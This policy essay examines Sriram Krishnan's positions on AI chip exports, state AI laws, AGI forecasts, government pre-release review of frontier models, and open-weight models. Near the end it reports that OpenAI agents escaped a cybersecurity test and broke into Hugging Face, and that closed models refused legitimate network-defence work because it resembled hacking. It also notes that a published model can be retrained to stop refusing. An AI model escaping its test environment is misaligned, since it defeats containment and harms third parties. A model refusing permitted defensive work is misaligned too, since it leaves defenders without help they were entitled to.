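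Most of the approved chips may never have arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A 25 percent tariff on that amount would be $600 million. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips.

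It did so days after Huang stepped down amid allegations of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. This Singapore company rented computing power to Chinese firms, and American investigators suspected it of diverting chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against such remote access. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and data centre operators anywhere will find it harder to serve Chinese customers, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Critics of the Gulf deals had warned about this gap eighteen months earlier. According to the department's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This was a sharp change, as the White House had generally left Commerce to write its own rules.

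Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further limits on older chips were necessary. By the end of the month, Huang was back in his job and lawmakers in both parties were calling for tighter controls (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). It was not yet law on 4 December. If it passes, Krishnan's critics in Congress will have temporarily made his promise not to give China "our best" a legal requirement.

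### California's rules and SB 1047

Krishnan also used the race with China as an argument against state laws. He told the Politico audience that AI was at an early stage, like the internet in the 1990s, and that heavy rules could stifle it. He accepted that government had some role, for instance in testing standards, but said "we don't want California to set the rules for AI".

He explained this more fully to Quinn in July 2026, saying that a start-up with a new model should not have to hire lawyers to work out how to launch it in 50 states. He added that, in practice, big states such as California and New York set the rules for everyone. Lawyers call this the California effect, in which companies follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere because making separate versions of a product costs too much.

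The two complaints don't fit together well. If every company follows California's rules everywhere, each has only one set of rules to follow, so the objection must be to what those rules require. Krishnan's example from Europe has the same problem. He said he couldn't use Meta's Muse Spark model there because Meta had found a European launch too complicated. But the European Union's AI Act is a single law for 27 countries, which is roughly what he wanted for the 50 states. His example is evidence against strict rules, including strict federal ones.

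His main example of a bad state law was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. He told Quinn that it "essentially tried to ban open source across the country", because chief executives would have had "personal criminal liability" for what happened with their models. Andreessen Horowitz, where Krishnan was then a partner, had campaigned against the bill.

The final text of SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would not have made chief executives criminally liable for what their models did. It would have let the state's attorney general bring civil suits for financial penalties and court orders. An earlier version required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so prosecutors could have charged an executive for knowingly lying, but not for harm the model caused. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024.

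Krishnan had better grounds for worrying about open models. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Meta's largest open-weight model that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, had used about 3.8 × 10^25, a little over a third of the threshold, but later models would have crossed it. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have remained responsible for copies other people modified, unless somebody spent more than $10 million on the retraining. A company can't supervise strangers who have downloaded its model, so cautious lawyers might well have advised against publishing it. But the bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. The bill could have discouraged companies from publishing the largest models, which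 is a serious objection, but it did not ban open source.

Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, thirteen days after Krishnan's Politico interview. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The case for state laws

The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told the Axios summit in September that a moratorium was still under consideration and that he was working on it with the White House.

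Many defenders of state laws were Republicans. In a May 2025 letter, forty state attorneys general from both parties told Congress that it had done little, while states had acted against harms people were already suffering, such as sexually explicit deepfakes and algorithms that landlords use to set rents. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, said Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections of its own. Amodei preferred a national standard, but he argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt when no federal plan existed to replace the state laws.

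They shared a worry that state laws would be overridden before Congress passed a national one. Quinn agreed with Krishnan that a patchwork was bad, but pointed out that Congress had tried for years to pass a national privacy law and failed. If it had overridden state privacy laws at the start of that effort, Americans would have spent those years without either kind of law. Krishnan would presumably reply that a bad California law can do national damage while Congress is still debating. That is a stronger reason to override particular laws than to stop all of them.

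### The December 2025 order and the four Cs

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, with Krishnan in the Oval Office. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked his advisers to draft a national law for Congress. An executive order can't override a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so the order mostly gave states reasons to hold back from regulating AI.

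Krishnan told Quinn that the order protected people in four areas, which he called the four Cs:

- **Creators:** nobody should be able to make a song and pretend to be Taylor Swift.
- **Communities:** people should have rights over data centres built near them.
- **Children:** models should not encourage young users to do unhealthy things.
- **Censorship:** developers should remove bias from their models.

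The list covers much of what Blackburn and other Republicans had complained about, which probably made the policy more acceptable to them. But Krishnan overstated what the order does. It mentions the four subjects in a single sentence, as matters for a future national law to address. It also directs the drafters of that law not to override state laws on child safety or, for the most part, on data centres. The order gives musicians no new rights if someone copies their voices, so they would still have to rely on existing law, including laws like Tennessee's.

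Quinn had asked about deepfakes and the use of AI in hiring. Krishnan first asked for Quinn's opinion, and later said that the four Cs "capture all the issues that you talked about". The four Cs cover some deepfakes, but they cover hiring only if "bias" includes it. The order suggests that it doesn't, since the only state law it names as harmful is a Colorado act against discrimination by algorithms.

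By the time of that interview, in late July 2026, the administration had published a framework for a national law, and Krishnan said many people on the right and some on the left were working to get it passed. He was "very hopeful" but would not predict that it would pass. Congress had still not overridden state laws, so companies still had to comply with California's.

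## August 2025 to July 2026: AGI, catastrophic risk and checks on new models

### The post about "imminent AGI"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and after months of hype many users found it disappointing. In response, Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and said he would write about it separately. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

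Much of the administration's policy looks better if he was right, because selling chips abroad and measuring success by market share suit a long commercial contest better than a short race to AGI.

Mowshowitz replied in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). He agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5 and that the model was only a small step up from o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. But he argued that GPT-5 was a very large improvement on the original GPT-4 and arrived about when the trend suggested it would. OpenAI had released only one model between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so this time the public got the improvement gradually. He added that even a real disappointment from one company would not have shown that progress everywhere was years away.

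He also quoted a commentator called Prinz, who thought the argument depended on how OpenAI had named its products. The company could have given the name "GPT-5" to o3 four months earlier, or waited four months and given it to an unreleased model that had just reached gold-medal standard in the international olympiads for mathematics and programming.

Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's post was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months, or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 did reveal something about what OpenAI had coming. But governments plan further ahead than that, and he complained that officials ruled out AGI in the very near term and then made policy as if it were decades away. By 9 September, GPT-5 was the only reason he had heard Krishnan give for his view, and he said he looked forward to the full explanation.

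Krishnan would have been right to make the narrower claim that some bold forecasts had failed. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and Mowshowitz put the true figure in September at about 40 percent, with less than that going into finished products. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still thought that companies could build extremely powerful AI by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz said he would be very surprised if that happened, but he didn't think anyone could rule it out.

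The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that moving one's best guess for AGI from six years away to fifteen makes little difference to what one should do. The chance of something drastic within three years matters more, and a government that puts this chance at 20 percent should prepare for it even though it probably won't happen. Krishnan's post leaves no room for that kind of preparation because it treats the prospect as already proven wrong.

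AI progress did not slow down after GPT-5. By the following spring, Anthropic had a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the White House wanted time to protect power plants and banks from it. The post was wrong as a forecast of the pace of progress, though it may still be right on its narrowest reading, since whether the models of late 2026 count as AGI depends on the definition. In July 2026, after leaving government, Krishnan told John Quinn that he was "very much a believer that we are riding this exponent", and that countries were only starting to recognize the consequences. Someone who believes in exponential progress can still think AGI is some way off, but can't consistently give GPT-5's disappointing performance as the reason.

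The writer Sebastian Mallaby gave a better argument for calling AGI a distraction in a discussion on the Council on Foreign Relations website. He called the goal of superintelligence the "singularity delusion". He doubts that companies and armies will let a very clever model work out for itself how to help them, because people will insist on supervision and caution. That is a good reason to expect careful institutions to adopt AI slowly, but it applies less to criminals.

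A model does not have to be AGI to be dangerous. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, was more certain than ever that language models would not become a true general intelligence. He still saw around a 20 percent chance that they would transform the world or destroy humanity, and accepted that the right policy might be much the same either way.

### Risk in Biden's order and in the AI Action Plan

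Krishnan told Quinn that the Biden administration "purely focused on existential risks". This isn't true of Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had long sections on privacy, civil rights, workers and consumers. It also had a section on attracting foreign AI talent, a cause Krishnan was criticized for supporting in 2024.

The order did address severe risks, in a fairly practical way. The safety tests that companies had to report included checks on whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or find and exploit software flaws. The second ability was the one that alarmed the Trump administration in 2026.

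Krishnan also said that he and his colleagues had never been blind to risk, and told listeners to read the AI Action Plan. He has a point, because the plan warned that the most powerful models might soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It recommended that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with the companies that make frontier models to test them for these risks.

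America's AI Action Plan also acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model hard to trust in war or anywhere else lives are at stake. To address this, it proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack.

The plan's biosecurity section is its strictest. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and a terrorist could try to do the same. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that check both the order and the customer. It called for ways to enforce this rather than relying on voluntary promises. So the administration was willing to impose compulsory checks when it took a danger seriously, although it preferred voluntary ones for the AI models themselves.

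When Krishnan summarised the plan's aims in September 2025, he left out all of this, including the part about biological weapons.

### "Less focused on doomerism"

Krishnan was blunter at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he said the European Union should care more about innovation and be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism", according to the Revolving Door Project. "Doomerism" is a dismissive word for the view that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe.

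Too much worry about catastrophe is an odd charge to bring against the EU's AI Act. Most of the act concerns ordinary harms, such as software that screens job applicants unfairly or a medical device that makes mistakes. Only a small part deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. One can fairly call the act burdensome, as Krishnan has, but the paperwork a company must complete for its recruitment software does not stem from fear of catastrophe.

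The rest of the delegation took the same line. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), Kratsios also said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, arguing that it would subject the technology to "bureaucracies and centralised control". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, answered at the same summit that nobody could ignore the safety and security of society, according to NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored* (2026).

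The American position was closer to the mood of the summit. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and America, compared the summit's declaration with the one from the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The Delhi declaration doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety", which the Bletchley text repeats as it spells out the threats from frontier systems.

### Mythos and the early look at new models

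Within about two months the White House was dealing with a risk from a frontier model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. It restricted access to selected organisations that would use the model to secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a related model for general use, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from using its hacking abilities.

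In the July interview, Quinn said the administration had begun by opposing regulation but had since temporarily blocked Claude Mythos 5 and restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and he asked Krishnan whether it had flip-flopped. Krishnan disputed "all of those characterizations", but his explanation conceded much of what Quinn had said. He said the government felt it had been "caught by surprise" and wanted time to make critical systems safe. Law Disrupted's summary of the episode says that the administration intervened to slow the release of some advanced models, and that this was consistent with its wish for rapid innovation.

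Krishnan defended himself by saying that "two things can be true at the exact same time": a government can refuse to make companies hire lawyers and apply to an agency before each launch, and still step in when a model threatens national infrastructure. These positions are compatible, and the AI Action Plan had already proposed testing models for this kind of danger, so the change was smaller than Quinn suggested. But the plan did not propose delaying a release. In February Krishnan had been telling Europeans to worry less about governance, so his public statements changed more than the written policy did.

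In Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), published in September, Virkkunen likewise said that the EU and the US often ended up addressing the same safety concerns, even while the administration was urging other countries not to copy Europe.

The government's surprise is harder to understand. Krishnan told Quinn that Anthropic had approached the administration on its own initiative, and that officials knew about the model a week or two before Project Glasswing became public. That was little time to secure a country's banks and power stations. If Trump had kept Biden's order, the government might not have learned of the model any sooner, since the timing would have depended on when Anthropic ran its tests. But the government would have had a right to the results, whereas in 2026 it relied on Anthropic to contact it voluntarily.

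The administration then set out to make such calls routine. Krishnan pointed Quinn to an executive order from around mid-June. He said it promised there would be no regulatory body or licensing regime for AI, though he admitted he had forgotten the exact wording. He said the review would be voluntary and cover only models with very advanced abilities in hacking and perhaps one or two other fields. The people who protect the country's systems would see such a model "maybe a few days" before its enemies did.

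A few days may be enough for Microsoft, but Krishnan, crediting Vance for the example, justified the policy by citing an Indiana water treatment plant with a small security budget. A plant like that can take months to install an available update. Early access for the government helps it only if someone in Washington is ready to find the flaws, get the software's makers to fix them and help thousands of small utilities install the fixes. Krishnan didn't describe any arrangement for this.

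### Could the government block a model?

Quinn asked whether the government could look at a model and block its release. Krishnan replied, quoting Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. He then called the question "theoretical and moot" because, he said, the companies and the government shared goals and worked so well together.

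This doesn't answer Quinn's question, just as the four Cs hadn't answered his question about AI in hiring. A power to block matters when a company and the government disagree, and a company has a strong reason to disagree if it has spent billions of dollars on a model and a rival is about to release a similar one. Quinn had also started from two cases in which, as he understood it, the government had already held models back. If he was right, the question wasn't theoretical, and Krishnan didn't correct him.

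A voluntary scheme might still work, because companies don't want to be responsible for a blackout and they depend on the government for contracts and export licences. Some would hesitate to call the scheme voluntary because of that dependence. Unless a rule says when officials may ask for a delay and how long it can last, a company can't easily tell a request from an order. A published rule would also give developers the clarity and predictability that Krishnan had spent eighteen months arguing they need.

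### Regulators, reactors and film ratings

Krishnan was much more definite about what the government would not do. He ruled out formal licensing in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), which appeared days after he left. The FDA must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. Krishnan told Quinn that under Trump no company would ever need months of approval and a crowd of lawyers to launch a model.

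His other cautionary example was nuclear power. Before this administration, he said, "for thirty plus years, not a single reactor was approved". That is false, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012 and two more in South Carolina the next month. Both Georgia reactors were running before Trump returned to office. Krishnan may have been thinking of the period before 2012, when the commission had last authorised construction of a new power reactor in 1978.

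The correction also weakens the lesson he draws from nuclear power. The Georgia reactors came in about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, and the owners in South Carolina abandoned theirs half-built. All four had their licences by then. Slow approval did hurt nuclear power, but so did the difficulty of building reactors. Krishnan's worry is better founded for AI in one respect, because a six-month review could outlast a model's whole time at the frontier, whereas a year's delay is a small part of a reactor's life of sixty years or more.

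Quinn then asked about international regulation. President Xi Jinping of China had been calling for international bodies or standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just published a proposal for what Quinn understood to be a US-led global watchdog that would review models for 30 days. Quinn said Sam Altman, Satya Nadella and Elon Musk had all spoken well of the proposal.

Krishnan firmly opposed giving an international body control of American AI. He thought this would hand America's lead to "a bunch of bureaucrats" far away who did not have the country's interests at heart, and he expected the result to resemble Europe's cookie banners. But he called Hassabis's plan "wonderful" and said Quinn had misread it. As Krishnan understood it, the industry would run the proposed body itself, because the companies have the talent and computing power to judge models. He also wanted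 allied countries' AI companies to have some part in it.

He compared it to the film industry's trade association, the MPAA, which rates films so that governments don't have to. A studio can release a film without a rating, although many cinemas won't show it. Krishnan did not say whether he wanted a body with similarly limited power or one like the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, which works under a federal regulator and can expel a firm from the business. He also did not say whether he accepted the 30 days, which is several times longer than the early look he had just called reasonable.

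| Arrangement | Who checks | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Companies test; the government gets the results | No |
| Early look, as Krishnan described it | Government, by agreement with the company | Krishnan called the question moot |
| FDA approval of medicines | Government | Yes |
| Film ratings | Industry | No, but cinemas may refuse the film |

The biggest developers would probably write an industry body's standards, and they could write ones that they can afford to meet and a start-up can't. This ought to trouble Krishnan in particular, since he had made the same complaint about California. A company that publishes its models might fare worst, because its competitors on the committee sell closed ones.

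### The Hugging Face break-in and open-weight models

Krishnan still wanted American companies to publish more models, as he had in 2025. When Quinn brought up Kimi K3, an impressive new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Krishnan agreed that America's lead was small because developers can build open-weight models "very, very close to the frontier". He said businesses like open-weight models because they are cheaper and companies can adapt them and keep control of them. He also said they were good for security and gave a recent example.

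In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. By Krishnan's account, Hugging Face asked the leading closed models to help defend it, but they refused because the work looked like hacking. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, which worked. Krishnan called this "a wonderful advertisement for open weight models", though he would have much preferred an American model.

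The story shows a real fault in the closed models. Defending a network involves much of the same work as attacking one, such as reading malicious code and looking for weak points, so a model that refuses all of it can't help defenders. But a company can fix this without publishing its model, by checking who its customers are and relaxing the safeguards for those who defend networks. This is more or less what Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

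Publishing the model's weights relaxes the safeguards for everybody, because an attacker can download the model, retrain it to stop refusing, and run it in private, where no company can see what he is doing or cut him off. Earlier in the interview, Krishnan had worried about a "17-year-old script kiddie somewhere in Eastern Europe" getting abilities like those of Mythos. An open-weight model with those abilities is the easiest way for the teenager to get them, and even if the government saw the model before release, nobody could take it back afterwards.

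Krishnan has a decent reply, which is that Chinese companies will publish their models whatever America does. If attackers can already download a good Chinese model, an equally good American one gives them little new, and it gives defenders a model they may trust more. This argument holds only while the American model is no better at hacking than the Chinese ones. Krishnan wanted America to win on open-weight models, but he didn't tell Quinn what should happen if an American company was about to publish one as capable as Mythos.
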